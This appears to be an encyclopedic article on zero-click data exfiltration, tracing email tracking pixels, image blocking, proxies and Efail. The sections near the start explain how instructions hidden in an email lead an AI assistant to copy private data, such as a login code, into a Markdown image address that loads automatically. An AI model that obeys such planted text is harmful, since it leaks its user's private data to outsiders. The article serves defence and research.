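# Defences against zero-click data exfiltration in email clients and AI assistants

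## How data can leave without a click

Zero-click data exfiltration is the unauthorised sending of private data out of a computer system without the victim clicking or approving anything. The data usually leaves through requests that email clients and AI assistants make automatically when they fetch pictures, link previews and web pages from outside servers to display a message in full. Each request goes to an address, and any private data in that address is sent with it.

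Email senders introduced a mild form of the problem when they began putting remote images in messages to find out who had opened them. AI assistants introduced a severe form, since they can read a person's mail and files and then write a web address that contains what they read. Defences against tracking images only partly prevent this because of how web requests work.

### From the screen to the outsider's log

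An email or a chat answer usually contains its text but not its pictures. The pictures are remote content: they sit on an outside server, and the message holds only an address for each one. Take this address, with an invented six-digit login code in it:

`pictures.example/banner.png?code=493817`

*URI Generic Syntax* (2005), the technical standard for addresses from the IETF, which sets many of the internet's standards, divides an address into parts. A full address begins with a prefix such as "https", which sets the method of transfer. The host, here `pictures.example`, identifies the server. The path, `/banner.png`, runs up to the question mark and usually names a file. The query is whatever follows the question mark, and websites use it for things like a search term or a picture size. The standard sets rules for which characters may appear, but not for what they mean. Characters that aren't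 allowed are written as codes. A space becomes `%20`, for example, so the IETF's sample file name "Laguna Beach" becomes `Laguna%20Beach`. An address can therefore carry a sentence from a private email as easily as a number.

Now suppose that a bank has just sent the user the code 493817, and that a message on the user's screen contains an image with the address above. How the code got there matters a great deal, but the mechanics do not depend on it:

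1. The program lays out the message, comes to the image and reads its address.
2. It looks up the host `pictures.example` and connects to that server.
3. It sends the server a request for `/banner.png?code=493817`. Path and query travel together.
4. The server writes a line in its log and sends back a picture, or an error.

The user has seen a message appear, perhaps with a small gap in it. The owner of the server has a new line to read. Apache's *Log Files*, part of the manual for a widely used web server program, explains such a line field by field. In the example its main entries would be these:

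| Field | Entry | What the outsider learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network address | 198.51.100.23 | Roughly where the user is |
| Time | 5 December 2026, 09:14:07 | When the program displayed the message |
| Request line | GET /banner.png?code=493817 | The login code |
| Status code | 404 | The server had no such picture |
| Size of the reply | 210 | Nothing useful |

Another common log format adds the name and version of the program that made the request. Because the user's own software delivered the code, the outsider could read it in a log file without breaking into anything.

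The 404 ("not found") in the table does not prevent the leak. The University of Cambridge's *Access logs*, a page of course notes on running a web server, shows a log line for a page that does not exist, with the full request recorded beside the error. Once the request reaches the server, the data has leaked, whether the server returns a picture, an error or nothing. A defence that inspects the returned picture therefore acts too late.

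Encryption does not help either. *Never Send Sensitive Information in the URL, Even Over HTTPS* (Miessler, 2015) explains that an encrypted connection protects the whole address in transit, including the query, but the receiving server, which here belongs to the outsider, can still log it. Sending sensitive data in a URL is poor practice even between honest parties. *Sensitive data does not get sent in the URL*, a guideline from the web security organisation OWASP, warns that such data ends up in the browser's history and in the logs of the server and any proxy on the way.

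### Who writes the address

The sender of an email writes the web address of each remote image before sending the message. The address can therefore normally hold only what the sender already knows, typically a number that identifies one recipient, and not, for example, a code that the recipient's bank will issue next week. When a request with that number arrives, the sender learns that the recipient's email program displayed the message, and the server log records the time and a rough location. Marketers do this with tracking pixels, which are images too small to notice. Privacy International's *A guide to blocking email tracking pixels* describes the request as, in practice, a notification to the server. The request intrudes on the recipient's privacy but doesn't expose the rest of the mailbox.

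An AI assistant can write an image's address after receiving the user's private data, whereas the sender of an ordinary email writes it beforehand. The assistant's large language model, a program that produces text in response to text, receives the user's question along with any emails and files the assistant has found relevant, and then writes the answer. If the answer includes an image, the model can copy the login code from the bank's email into the query string of the image's address.

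Chat programs unintentionally make this easy. Models commonly write their answers in Markdown, a plain-text notation for headings, links and images that the program turns into formatted output. A Markdown image consists of a short description and an address, marked as an image by punctuation. The Embrace The Red security blog post *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground* describes a flaw in which the chat program converts this notation into an ordinary web-page image and the browser loads it from the given address, which can end with text from the conversation.

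An attacker can trigger this behaviour through indirect prompt injection, by hiding instructions in an email, page or file that the assistant reads and follows as if the user had given them. Email suits this attack well because anyone can send one. Microsoft (2025), in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, describes the risk as the model misinterpreting data as instructions. The idea dates from Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the chatbot's user typed any hostile instructions. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once an assistant retrieves text from elsewhere, a stranger can supply the instructions, and they compared processing retrieved text to running unknown program code.

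No complete fix exists within the model itself. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that the problem arises because the user's question, the developer's rules and the stranger's email all end up in a single sequence of text, and the model cannot reliably rank them by origin. Malicious instructions are also hard to filter. Reddy and Gujral (2025) note in *EchoLeak* that developers can strictly check structured input against a fixed format, but an instruction in plain language can be worded in endless ways.

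The sender of a tracking pixel could only put data they already knew in its address. An injected instruction removes this limit, because the sender only has to describe the data ("the latest login code") and the model looks it up.

### What counts as zero-click

An attack is zero-click if it works through ordinary use of the program, without the victim having to click anything, open the hostile message or approve any step. Reddy and Gujral examine a 2025 flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant that illustrates the difference between one-click and zero-click attacks. If the assistant's answer contains a link with private data in its address, the data leaves only when the user clicks, so the attack is one-click. An image with the same data in its address makes the attack zero-click, because the program sends the data when it fetches the image, as soon as the answer appears.

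Asking an assistant a question does not count as a click under the definition above, even if the assistant reads an outsider's email to answer it. Suppose a user types "Summarise my recent emails". The assistant searches the mailbox, including unread messages, finds the outsider's email among the matches and passes it to the model. The user never opened that email and may not know that it arrived. People ask such questions all day, and nothing in this one refers to the outsider's message. Microsoft and the US vulnerability database also classed the Copilot flaw as requiring no user interaction, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

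The attack works only if the search retrieves the planted email, which may not happen in a full mailbox. But Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) found in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* that an ordinary request to summarise emails on a common topic can be enough to retrieve a single planted message.

A tracking pixel does not quite meet the strict definition, because it normally loads only when someone opens the message. However, it relies on the same automatic fetch, and many of the same defences apply.

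### The lethal trifecta

An assistant is open to this kind of theft if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". An assistant that answers questions about a mailbox has the first two because the mailbox is private and strangers can write to it. It also has the third if its chat window loads images.

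In *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, a running collection on his blog, Willison argues that the only reliable protection is to remove an assistant's access to private data, its exposure to untrusted content, or its ability to send data out, and that the last is generally the easiest to remove. Removing private data would defeat the purpose of most assistants. Untrusted content is hard to keep out because a stranger's text can arrive by so many paths. But a chat program that cannot load outside pictures is still useful.

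*The Economist* took a different view in September 2025, proposing that AI engineers learn from the builders of Victorian England, who could not trust their iron and so built with plenty of redundancy. On that view, several imperfect filters together might be good enough. Willison answers that 99% is a failing grade in security, because an attacker will find the remaining 1%. This seems right for deliberate theft. Iron fails by accident, but an attacker can keep changing the wording until something gets through, and imperfect filters may all miss the same wording.

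The word "easiest" in Willison's advice is harder to defend, because he also calls the ways in which a tool can send data out "almost limitless". They include an image, a request to another program, and even a link that the user might click. By June 2025 he had listed more than a dozen affected products, and he reports that their makers had promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the way out. This is good evidence that a maker can close a known route quickly, but much weaker evidence that anyone can find every route in advance.

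### Block, change or delay

Defences against a request that leaks data either block the request, change who sends it or what it contains, or delay it. The log line from the example is a convenient way to test each type.

Blocking prevents a program from sending requests to an outsider. The least selective method is to load no remote images, as the email client Thunderbird does when the user switches remote content off, but this leaves gaps where the pictures should be. A more selective method is an allowlist, which names the only sites or addresses that a program may contact. Websites usually impose one through a Content Security Policy (CSP), which the site sends with a page and the browser enforces on images, scripts and other requests. In one example from W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026), a working draft by the web's main standards body, the policy allows images from a single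 site, and an image from any other site produces a network error. The browser checks the policy before it sends a request, so a blocked request carries no data out.

W3C lists exfiltration among the harms that a Content Security Policy (CSP) can reduce, but warns that protection depends on the loosest rule. A policy that allows images from anywhere still lets data out to anywhere, even if it blocks everything else. A rule can also specify a host and a path but not a query, so if `pictures.example` is on the list, the browser sends `code=493817` there without checking it. A CSP restricts only the browser. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes an attack on ChatGPT's research agent in which the request left from the provider's own servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring might show no trace of it.

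A program can also send the request in altered form. An image proxy is a server that fetches pictures on the user's behalf, so the log shows the proxy's network address instead of the user's. Apple Mail has an option that hides the network address and also loads remote content when a message arrives, so the time in the log is almost useless for telling when the user opened it. These measures work well against tracking pixels, and the user still gets the pictures. But a proxy doesn't protect the login code, because it normally has to pass on the path and the query to fetch the right picture, which leaves the request line in the table unchanged. Protecting that line requires controlling what the address contains, for instance by refusing any address that the model has composed itself.

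A request hold delays a request, without changing it, until a person or a program has checked it. Gmail's setting to ask before displaying external images is similar but simpler, and it is close to plain blocking because the images never load unless the user acts. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a warning that shows the user an unverified address before ChatGPT opens it and explains that the address may include information from the conversation.

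A hold is useful because it comes before anything is sent, when everything the address would reveal can be read in one line of text and refusing means the user loses only a picture or a page. Once the data has been sent, nobody can recall it. Some secrets also expire during the hold. A login code that is valid for ten minutes is worthless to an outsider who receives it after eleven.

However, the check adds a delay and may be unreliable. OpenAI observes that frequent warnings can train people to click through them without thinking. A program doesn't have that problem, but it has to recognise secrets, which is harder than the example makes it look. If the label were `v` instead of `code`, 493817 could just as well be the version number of a picture.

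## To about 2012: email clients stop loading remote images unasked

A plain-text email contains nothing for the reader's email client to fetch, so opening it sends nothing back to the sender. Email clients lost that protection when they began to display messages written in HTML, the language of web pages, which allows remote images. Marketers and spammers soon used these images to track recipients, and from 2003 the makers of the main clients responded by blocking them until the reader asked to see them.

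### What one picture reveals

"Web bug" was an early name for the tracking pixel. *The Web Bug FAQ* (Smith, 1999) listed Barnes & Noble, eToys and Microsoft among the companies that had put them in marketing emails. The sender included the recipient's email address in the image's URL, either in plain text or encoded. When the email client loaded the image, the server received the time, the IP address, the type of program and any cookie it had previously set. Marketers used this data to count a campaign's readers and to drop people who never opened the emails. Spammers used it to find out which addresses on their lists were in use.

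A cookie is a short piece of text that a web server stores in a browser and gets back with later requests. Advertising companies used cookies to build records of people's browsing, which were supposedly anonymous because a cookie identifies a browser and not a person. Smith (1999), in *The Cookie Leak Security Hole in HTML Email messages*, described how a picture in an email removes this anonymity. The request for the picture carries both the cookie and, in its query, the recipient's email address, so the company can add the address to its record of that browser. Webmail is especially exposed because the same browser displays the mail and visits the websites.

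A reader who reopens a message may load the picture again, and several log entries reveal more than one. Xu, Hao and colleagues, in *Privacy Risk Assessment on Email Tracking*, sent thank-you emails with tracking pixels to people who had taken part in an earlier study. One recipient, whom they call Alice, opened hers eight times within twelve hours. From the log they inferred that on Friday evening she went from one small town in New York State to the next and returned shortly before midnight. But the towns are only 2.3 miles apart, and the paper puts the precision of such locations at tens of kilometres, so the trip may never have happened. The evidence is better for their other example, Bob, whose opens of two emails traced a trip from Sarajevo to Podgorica, 240 kilometres away, and back.

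### From a hidden setting to the default

Mozilla, the open-source project that grew out of Netscape's browser and mail program, argued about blocking remote images for four years before it changed its default. In 2000 a contributor, BenB, in *No server hits at HTML mailnews reading*, asked for a mail program that would not contact outside servers just because someone was reading a message. Netscape's developers put the request off, partly because their previous version had also contacted servers this way. They had built a blocker for images from sites the user chose. Other contributors replied that a reader has to encounter a site's image before blocking the site, and by then the sender has confirmation that the message was opened. The publisher of a financial newsletter objected to the change because remote images let him alert readers to news that broke after he had sent the email.

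By January 2003, Mozilla's mail program had a setting to block remote images, but few people knew about it. In *default setting for "Do not load remote images in M&NG messages"*, Vanden Berghe asked the developers to turn it on by default. They declined because most users expected images to load.

Spam pushed email providers towards blocking remote images. Microsoft let Hotmail users block images from strangers in May 2003, and Yahoo had introduced a blocking option earlier that year, according to Internet News' *Hotmail Targets Web Beacons* (2003). Outlook 2003 blocked remote content by default. Microsoft's *How to use the Automatic Picture Download Setting feature* gives tracking by junk mailers as the reason, and notes that previewing a message could be enough to alert them. For Outlook Express, its free email program, Microsoft also mentioned that blocking let people on dial-up connections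 choose which pictures were worth the wait. ClickZ's *Microsoft Outlook 2003 Puts Open Rates in Question* reported that AOL, MSN and Apple were also moving towards blocking images in autumn 2003.

Mozilla's developers then copied Outlook closely in Thunderbird, Mozilla's separate mail program. In *Message pane indicator for blocked image*, mscott, the programmer in charge, asked for a screenshot of Microsoft's version and built a similar bar with a "Show Images" button. He turned blocking on by default only after the button existed. Mozilla recorded the change in its notes on the test version of 13 August 2004, and it reached ordinary users in version 0.8. Mozilla's *Release Notes* for that version list it under improved privacy controls.

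Late in 2004 the marketing firm EmailLabs compared the main programs for ClickZ's *Blocked E-Mail Images*. Part of its comparison appears below.

| Program | Blocks remote images by default | Has a link to load one message's images | Loads images from people in the address book |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AOL 6.0 to 9.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gmail | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hotmail | No | Yes | Yes |
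| Yahoo | No | No | No |
| Outlook 2003 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outlook Express with Windows XP Service Pack 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Hotmail's entry is uncertain. A contributor to Vanden Berghe's discussion reported that Hotmail had recently begun blocking images by default, and the report helped persuade Mozilla's developers to reopen the question.

### How a client holds content back

A client that blocks remote content still shows the text. Outlook 2003 put a red X where each picture should have been and a bar above the message that the reader could click to download the pictures. Thunderbird's message renderer checked a set of rules before requesting anything from outside. If the blocking setting was on and the sender was not in the address book, Thunderbird blocked the request and drew a border with a broken-picture icon. For suspected junk, it instead removed the remote content from the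 HTML before displaying the message.

Blocking images is not enough, because HTML can load many other kinds of remote content. A participant in BenB's discussion noted that any remote object, such as a style sheet (a file that sets fonts and colours), can serve as an involuntary receipt. The same is true of fonts, audio, video and frames that contain another web page. Microsoft took this into account in Outlook Web Access, its webmail program for companies. *How to Disable Blocking of Web Beacons* describes a block on any content that a sender could use for tracking, whether or not the sender was doing so. This rule is sound because a program can detect an outside address much more reliably than it can judge why the sender included it.

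Developers overlooked some elements that could load remote images. In 2004 a Thunderbird user, lp, reported in *Block loading of remote images lets TD backgrounds through* that a games company's newsletter could still load the background picture of a table cell. Acting on a message could also load blocked content. Outlook 2003 had to download it before the user could forward, reply to, edit or print a message, although it displayed a warning before most of these actions. A user told Mozilla that Thunderbird 0.8 also fetched remote images when forwarding a message, whatever the blocking setting. Someone who forwarded a suspicious email to ask a colleague about it could therefore confirm to the spammer that their address was in use.

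### Testing the blocks

A user cannot easily see such leaks, because a hidden request changes nothing on the screen. *Automated Email Privacy Tester* (Cardwell, 2010) describes a tool that finds them by sending the user an email with many kinds of remote element that point to Cardwell's server. A web page then lists the requests that arrive. If one arrives before the user has agreed to load anything, the block has failed. Cardwell had found flaws in Apple Mail, the iPhone, two Android mail programs, Thunderbird 3 and Outlook 2007, and knew of fixes for several. *New Version of The Email Privacy Tester* reports results from a later version with more tests. Android's own mail program, K-9 Mail and Hotmail all fetched the still picture shown before a video plays, and a light version of Outlook Web Access loaded pictures used as buttons.

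By 2016 the large clients did better. *Email clients tracking and privacy issues*, from the makers of the email editor Mosaico, used the tool to test eight popular programs. None of those that blocked images made a request before the tester gave permission. Once they had permission, the programs differed widely in what else they loaded, from style sheets to audio and video. The test covered only well-known clients, and Mosaico warned of serious flaws in some less common ones.

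Blocking every remote image did not prevent tracking in Evolution, a mail program for Linux. Web pages can contain prefetch hints, which prepare the browser for a site that the reader may visit next. One hint makes the program look up a host name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of network addresses. This look-up is normally just the step before a request, but a sender can track it by putting a unique code in the host name and running the DNS server that answers for it. Cardwell's *Evolution Mail Users Easily Trackable* reported in July 2025 that Evolution performed these look-ups with remote content switched off. The sender's server could log the time and the network address of the reader's DNS service. Cardwell's *Evolution Mail Users Easily Trackable Part 2* described a second hint, which is worse because it opens a connection in advance and exposes the reader's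 own network address.

Evolution displays messages using a software library called WebKitGTK. Neowin's *GNOME devs say sysadmin "smeared the project" with Evolution Mail privacy report* explains that the library should notify Evolution of each request so that Evolution can refuse it, but the library acted on the look-up hint without notifying Evolution. Evolution's developers therefore wanted the library's developers to fix the fault. This would have helped every program that uses the library, but the fault had been on record with them since August 2023. Cardwell suggested that Evolution meanwhile remove everything from a message except HTML known to be safe. That seems the better protection for readers, because it doesn't depend on the library reporting every request.

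A year later, Cardwell reported in *Evolution Mail Users Easily Trackable Part 3, One Year On* that the leaks were still there. He had gone back to using Evolution, but he first passed his incoming mail through Sanimail, a sanitiser he wrote to remove or rewrite dangerous parts of a message before display. Its standard mode keeps only elements listed as safe, so it also removes those nobody has yet thought to test, though this may spoil an unusual layout. A lighter mode removes only elements listed as bad.

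### Exceptions for known senders

Most clients that block images make exceptions for people the reader knows. Outlook 2003 had a list of safe senders, to which users could add all their contacts, and it always exempted messages from colleagues on the same company mail server. The exemption for colleagues did not cover messages they sent from outside. The caution made sense because a sender can write any name and address in the "From" line. Outlook Tips warned that a spammer could get images to load by putting the recipient's own address there, since many people have an entry for themselves in their contacts.

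Gmail's exception, added in July 2009, was harder to abuse. Gmail began to show images from anyone the user had emailed at least twice, if the message passed either of two checks on its origin, SPF or DKIM (de Kloet, 2009, *Now displaying images in messages from your contacts*). SPF compares the sending server with a list published by the sender's domain, and DKIM verifies a digital signature. A spammer could fake the "From" line, but would have found it much harder to pass either check as someone the user had written to twice.

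These rules suit photographs from relatives better than newsletters. A Thunderbird user complained in mscott's discussion that most remote images come from newsletters, whose senders people rarely keep in an address book, and asked for an "Always Allow" button. Marketers also wanted lasting permission. One told ClickZ in 2003 that the address book was "the silver bullet", and advised companies to give customers an incentive to add them to it. A reader who always allows a newsletter's images also lets its sender track the reader in every later issue. Checking the message's origin does not prevent this, because the company in the "From" line is the one doing the tracking.

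### How much there was to block

Two studies published in 2018 indicate what readers were exposed to when they loaded images. In *I never signed up for this!*, Englehardt, Han and Narayanan (2018) used a program to visit 15,700 websites and try to sign up for their mailing lists, with a different email address for each site. They received 12,618 emails from 902 senders, displayed them in a simulated webmail client that ran no scripts but loaded all other content, and searched the outgoing requests for the recipient's email address.

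They found content from third parties (companies other than the sender) in 85% of the emails. About 29% passed the recipient's email address to at least one third party. The researchers classified 62% of these leaks as intentional, mostly because the sender had written the address directly into the message's remote content. Another 1% were clearly accidental, and the rest could have been either.

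Many senders disguised the email address by hashing it, which turns it into a code of fixed length. This gives little privacy, because the same address always produces the same code, which companies can use to match their records. In Princeton CITP's *I never signed up for this!*, Englehardt estimated that a trillion guesses, costing about six US cents, would recover most email addresses in use from their codes.

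The study also tested blocking only known trackers, using two of the public lists that ad-blocking browser extensions rely on. These lists would have cut the leaks by 87%, but 51 of the 99 third parties would still have received at least one email address. The lists were made for the web, so they missed some third parties that tracked people mainly through email. Blocking all remote content would have stopped every one of these leaks. The percentages are for commercial mailing lists, and Englehardt and colleagues say they cannot tell how much tracking an ordinary mailbox contains.

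Xu and colleagues examined 44,449 emails from 2010 to 2017, a sample closer to an ordinary mailbox but drawn from few people. About 60% came from seven accounts belonging to five people, and the rest from an account subscribed to 300 popular websites. They found some form of tracking in 24.7% of the emails, but that figure includes links that track only when someone clicks them. Invisible pictures alone appeared in 17.3%. The share was 57.8% for travel companies and 0.6% for senders using email services such as Gmail and Hotmail. The total is far below Englehardt's 85% partly because Xu and colleagues looked for specific signs of tracking, while the 85% includes any third-party content, even fonts.

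In their experiment, Xu and colleagues sent 715 emails to real recipients and received image requests from 313 people. The other 402 may have ignored the message or blocked its image, but the researchers could not tell which from the log. For 210 of the 313, an image proxy made the request and hid the reader's location. In the team's survey of 291 people, 52% had not known that opening an email could expose them to tracking.

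### What readers lost, and what they could not see

Blocking all images protects the reader completely only if the client blocks all other remote content too, and it can make a marketing email unreadable. Some senders had made this worse by putting their text inside images to get it past spam filters, so readers who blocked images lost the text as well. A sender can include a written description for the client to show in place of a missing image, but in EmailLabs' 2004 comparison only Gmail displayed it.

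The reader also had to keep deciding whether to load images. One Mozilla contributor imagined an inbox containing both spam and a friend's email with pictures. Without a button, the reader would have to allow images in the settings, look at the pictures, and then block images again before opening the next message. He expected most people to give up and leave images on for good, leaving those who most needed protection with none. The "Show Images" button reduced the work to one click, but a reader with many newsletters still found it a nuisance. Some users wanted to stop being asked at all, and their complaints in *Allow loading of remote images by default* ended only when Thunderbird 31 made this easier.

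Xu and colleagues thought the main drawback was that the reader must load all the images in a message or none. Clicking to see a photograph also loads any tracking pixel in the same email. Users have asked Mozilla to let Thunderbird block only known trackers, but the request is still open.

The "load images" button was the first widely used request hold. The client holds image requests indefinitely and sends them only if the reader agrees, but it gives the reader almost no information for that decision. Outlook 2003 displayed a notice that it had blocked pictures to protect the reader's privacy, but did not show where the pictures would come from or what their addresses contained. The reader had to decide from the sender's name and the message text, both written by the sender.

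Showing the image addresses would have helped only a little. The address of one tracking pixel that Smith received in 1999 ended in a short string of letters that meant nothing to anyone but the sender. A simple text search of the waiting requests would have caught some other trackers, though. In Englehardt's collection, 77 of the 902 senders sent the recipient's email address to a third party in plain text.

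Blocking by default did not become universal. When Englehardt and colleagues tested 16 clients, five blocked images in all messages by default, and eight did so only in suspected spam. Thunderbird still blocks all remote content but lets the reader allow it for one message, a sender or a whole domain, according to Mozilla's *Remote Content in Messages*. Webmail from the hosting company Rackspace hides outside images until the reader clicks a bar (Rackspace, *Protection from external images in Webmail*). Gmail stopped blocking images by default when Google began to fetch them through its own proxy servers (Google, 2013). It now loads them automatically unless the sender or message looks suspicious, though Google's *Turn images on or off in Gmail* still describes an option to ask first.

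## 2013 to 2021: proxies, advance loading and the Efail attack

In December 2013 Google stopped asking most Gmail users whether to load pictures and began fetching the pictures for them. In 2021 Apple announced that its mail program would fetch pictures before anyone opened the message. Both changes hide much about the reader, but neither changes the contents of a picture's address. In 2018 researchers in Germany and Belgium got email programs to send out the text of encrypted messages inside such an address.

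### Gmail's proxy

In *Images Now Showing*, Gmail product manager Rae-Grant (2013) announced that Gmail would no longer ask users by default before displaying images. He explained that Gmail had asked because unknown senders might use images to attack the reader's computer, and that this was no longer necessary because Google's own servers would check images for malware. He did not mention tracking. Users who had already chosen to be asked kept that setting.

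The proxy works in four steps:

1. Gmail rewrites the address of each image so that it points to a Google server, with the original address attached. Word to the Wise's *Gmail deploys image proxy servers* (2013) concluded that this happened during delivery, because messages already in people's mailboxes still had the old addresses.
2. The reader opens the message, and the browser asks Google's server for the picture.
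3. Google's server requests the picture from the sender's server, using the full original address.
4. Google's server re-encodes the picture as a new file, which may remove malicious code hidden in the original, and passes it to the browser.

The privacy of the arrangement depends on when the third step happens. Valsorda (2013), in *How the new Gmail image proxy works*, tested this on the day of the announcement by sending himself a message with one picture, stored on his own server. The server received no request when the message appeared on his phone and then in his inbox. The request came when he opened the message, about two minutes after sending it. It came from a Google machine, and its browser was listed as an old version of Firefox on Windows. When his own browser had loaded the same picture directly, the log showed Chrome on a Mac, his preferred languages and a home connection in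 New York.

Google had therefore hidden the reader's identity and location, but not when they read the message. Valsorda compared the result to the "Seen" mark in a chat program. He thought the new default weakened privacy, since Gmail had previously sent no request until the reader agreed. Google still tells users that senders may sometimes know whether they have opened an email with an image. The 2013 help text, quoted in odd.blog's *Privacy* (2013), was more specific and mentioned "unique image links", which tracking pixels rely on.

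Some early press reports claimed that Google would store a copy of every image and so end email tracking. Valsorda found no stored copies; each time he loaded the picture through Google, his server received another request. Litmus' *Gmail adds image caching*, however, warned customers of an email tracking service that, because of stored copies, it could no longer detect when Gmail users forwarded or printed a message. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Email Functionality using Late Bound Content*, found that Gmail's website kept showing an old version of a picture until the user refreshed the page, although they had set their server to request that no copies be kept. The results may differ only because Google changed its system between the tests. A stored copy can hide only repeated openings, because if every recipient's picture has its own address, Google has no copy to show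 until that recipient first opens the message.

An email provider could avoid this by fetching every image when the message arrives. *SoK* (2018), a survey of email security, describes this as a way to hide when people read their mail. Gmail fetches images early only if the recipient has Gmail open when the message arrives, according to MessageBird's *Update on the Gmail App Prefetching Images* (2022). Twilio SendGrid's *What Is the Impact of Google Prefetching Opens?* reports that these early fetches made up roughly 2% or less of the openings the company recorded.

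### Apple loads the pictures first

Apple announced Mail Privacy Protection in June 2021. Apple Mail users could already block remote content, but MacRumors' *Apple Putting a Stop to Email Tracking Pixels With Mail Privacy Protection* (2021) describes the new feature as better because readers still see the whole message.

Apple's *Mail Privacy Protection & Privacy* states that Mail downloads remote content in the background after a message arrives, whether or not the user opens the message. The request passes through two relays, which are servers run by different organisations. The relay that the user's device contacts has the user's network address but no information about what the device is downloading, while the relay that contacts the sender's server has the content but not the address. Apple's *iCloud Private Relay Overview* (2021) describes a similar arrangement for web browsing. Word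 to the Wise's *Apple MPP reporting and geolocation* (2021) reports that image requests collected by the email company Mailchimp confirmed a connection between the mail and browsing systems.

Suppose the sender's server logs a request for an image at 09:14. If the reader's own program loads images when it displays them, someone was probably looking at the message then. If Apple's program made the request in the background, the log would be the same whether the reader opened the message at noon or deleted it unread, so the request is no longer evidence about the reader. Apple can therefore promise to hide when and how often the user views a message, and whether they forward it.

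Background loading protects the reader by changing when the request is sent, so it hides only what the timing would have revealed. A request for `pictures.example/banner.png?code=493817` delivers the login code whether it is sent at 03:00 through two relays or at 09:14 from the reader's own computer. Unlike a request hold, background loading as Apple describes it does not inspect the address, and it tends to send the request sooner.

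| What the sender can learn | Direct loading | Gmail's proxy | Apple's background loading, as Apple describes it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reader's network address | Yes | No | No |
| Device and program | Yes | No | Only a "generalized identity" |
| Time of opening | Yes | Usually, at least the first time | No |
| Fact of opening | Yes | Yes, if the image address is unique to the recipient | No |
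| Data written in the image address | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Background loading also lets spammers confirm that a message reached a working mailbox, which blocking prevents. If the message contains a unique picture, the request for that picture confirms delivery even if the mailbox's owner deletes the message unread.

Apple's feature may not always work as described. In *Apple's "Protect Mail Activity" Doesn't Work*, Cardwell tested it on two iPhones connected to his own mail account. Even after hours, Mail had not fetched the pictures in the background, and it requested them as soon as he opened the message. The requests went through Apple's relays, so his network address stayed hidden. A message with a prefetch hint caused a DNS look-up earlier, when it appeared in the message list. Cardwell reported this to Apple in early 2025, and Apple replied that the feature was working as expected and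 closed the case.

Cardwell wonders whether the cause is his type of account (IMAP, the usual way of connecting a mail program to an independent provider) or his location in the UK. His tests cannot show how common the fault is, and the experience of email marketers suggests that background loading happens on a large scale. But users cannot easily tell whether it is happening for them. Cardwell advises turning the feature off and selecting the two settings that then appear, which hide the network address and block all remote content.

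### Unreliable counts, stale pictures and trust

Gmail's proxy made it easier for senders to count how many Gmail users opened their emails. MarTech's *How Gmail Improved Security & Email Analytics by Caching Images* cites data from the email firm Return Path showing that Gmail's share of recorded openings rose from 2% to nearly 20%. Some of the increase probably came from readers whose openings had gone unrecorded because they never clicked to display images. However, senders could no longer tell where Gmail users were, because they all appeared to be in Mountain View, California, where Google has its headquarters.

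Apple's feature, by contrast, made the figures for email openings less reliable. In *How Apple Mail Privacy Protection changed email marketing*, a guide for marketers updated in November 2026, Rowles states that Apple accounts for most recorded openings and that open rates are inflated. He recommends judging a campaign by clicks and sales.

Medical researchers had the same problem. *Engagement with health research summaries via digital communication* (Ter Meer, Kamyar and colleagues, 2024) studied a newsletter for participants in a large US health study. Its main analysis of openings stopped in October 2021 because the open rate became less reliable after that. Until then, the average issue had an open rate of 29.5% but a click rate of only 2%. Clicks are better evidence of interest, but they miss readers who want only the summary. *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized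 climate disaster preparedness messaging* also had to allow for automatic openings. It reported an open rate of 54.9% for one version of an email and 53.2% for another, and judged the difference inconclusive.

The most common problem a proxy causes for readers is a missing or outdated picture. According to Google's *Set up an image URL proxy allowlist*, the proxy breaks images on internal networks, which Google's servers cannot reach, and some images that depend on a cookie in the reader's browser. Company administrators can list addresses that should bypass the proxy, though Google advises them to consult their security team first. Some do this for a security product, Mimecast's *CyberGraph 2.0*, which adds a warning banner to suspicious emails as a remote image so that it can change the warning later. Google may show a stored copy of the banner with an outdated status, so Mimecast asks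 its customers to exempt its site.

Advance loading would disrupt other uses of images that change after delivery. Jin and colleagues built a tool that turns part of an email, such as a credit card number, into a remote image that the sender's server can delete after a set number of viewings. The server counts each download as a viewing, so a program that downloads the image on arrival would use up a viewing before the recipient had seen anything.

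Apple's *If you see 'Unable to load remote content privately'* explains that Mail may be unable to use the relays when, for example, the device is on a virtual private network (VPN). Mail then withholds the content and offers a button to load it without the privacy protection, which leaves the reader with the same decision that Outlook users faced in 2003.

A proxy also moves some trust from the sender to whoever runs the proxy. This changes little for Gmail. Valsorda pointed out that Google already edited messages to remove dangerous HTML and could always have fetched the images in them. Apple's program also handles mail from other providers, so a single Apple proxy would have given the company a record of who received which images. Splitting that knowledge between two operators is a sensible solution as long as they do not combine their records. It works less well when the image address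 itself identifies the reader, as some in Englehardt's collection did. If the relay nearest the sender can read the full image address, it can identify the reader without the network address.

### Efail: decrypted mail inside an image address

S/MIME and OpenPGP are two standards for encrypting email so that only the sender's and recipients' programs can read it. Both are meant to keep a message private even from someone who has broken into the mail server. Companies and governments mostly use S/MIME. Human rights organisations have recommended OpenPGP to people at high risk, such as journalists.

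*Efail* (Poddebniak, Dresen and colleagues, 2018) describes how an intruder who has copies of encrypted emails, perhaps years old, can read them without having the key. The intruder alters one and sends it to someone who does have the key, either a recipient or the original sender. When that person opens the email, their email program decrypts the text. The alteration makes the decrypted text part of the address of a remote image, so the program sends the text to the intruder's server when it requests the image.

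Poddebniak and colleagues note that people had until then regarded automatic fetches in email only as a threat to privacy, because they reveal that someone has read a message. Unlike the sender of a tracking pixel, an Efail attacker leaves a gap in a web address, which the victim's email program fills with text the attacker has never seen. An AI assistant can leak data in the same way, but Efail needs no language model, only a program that decrypts text and then treats it as part of a web page.

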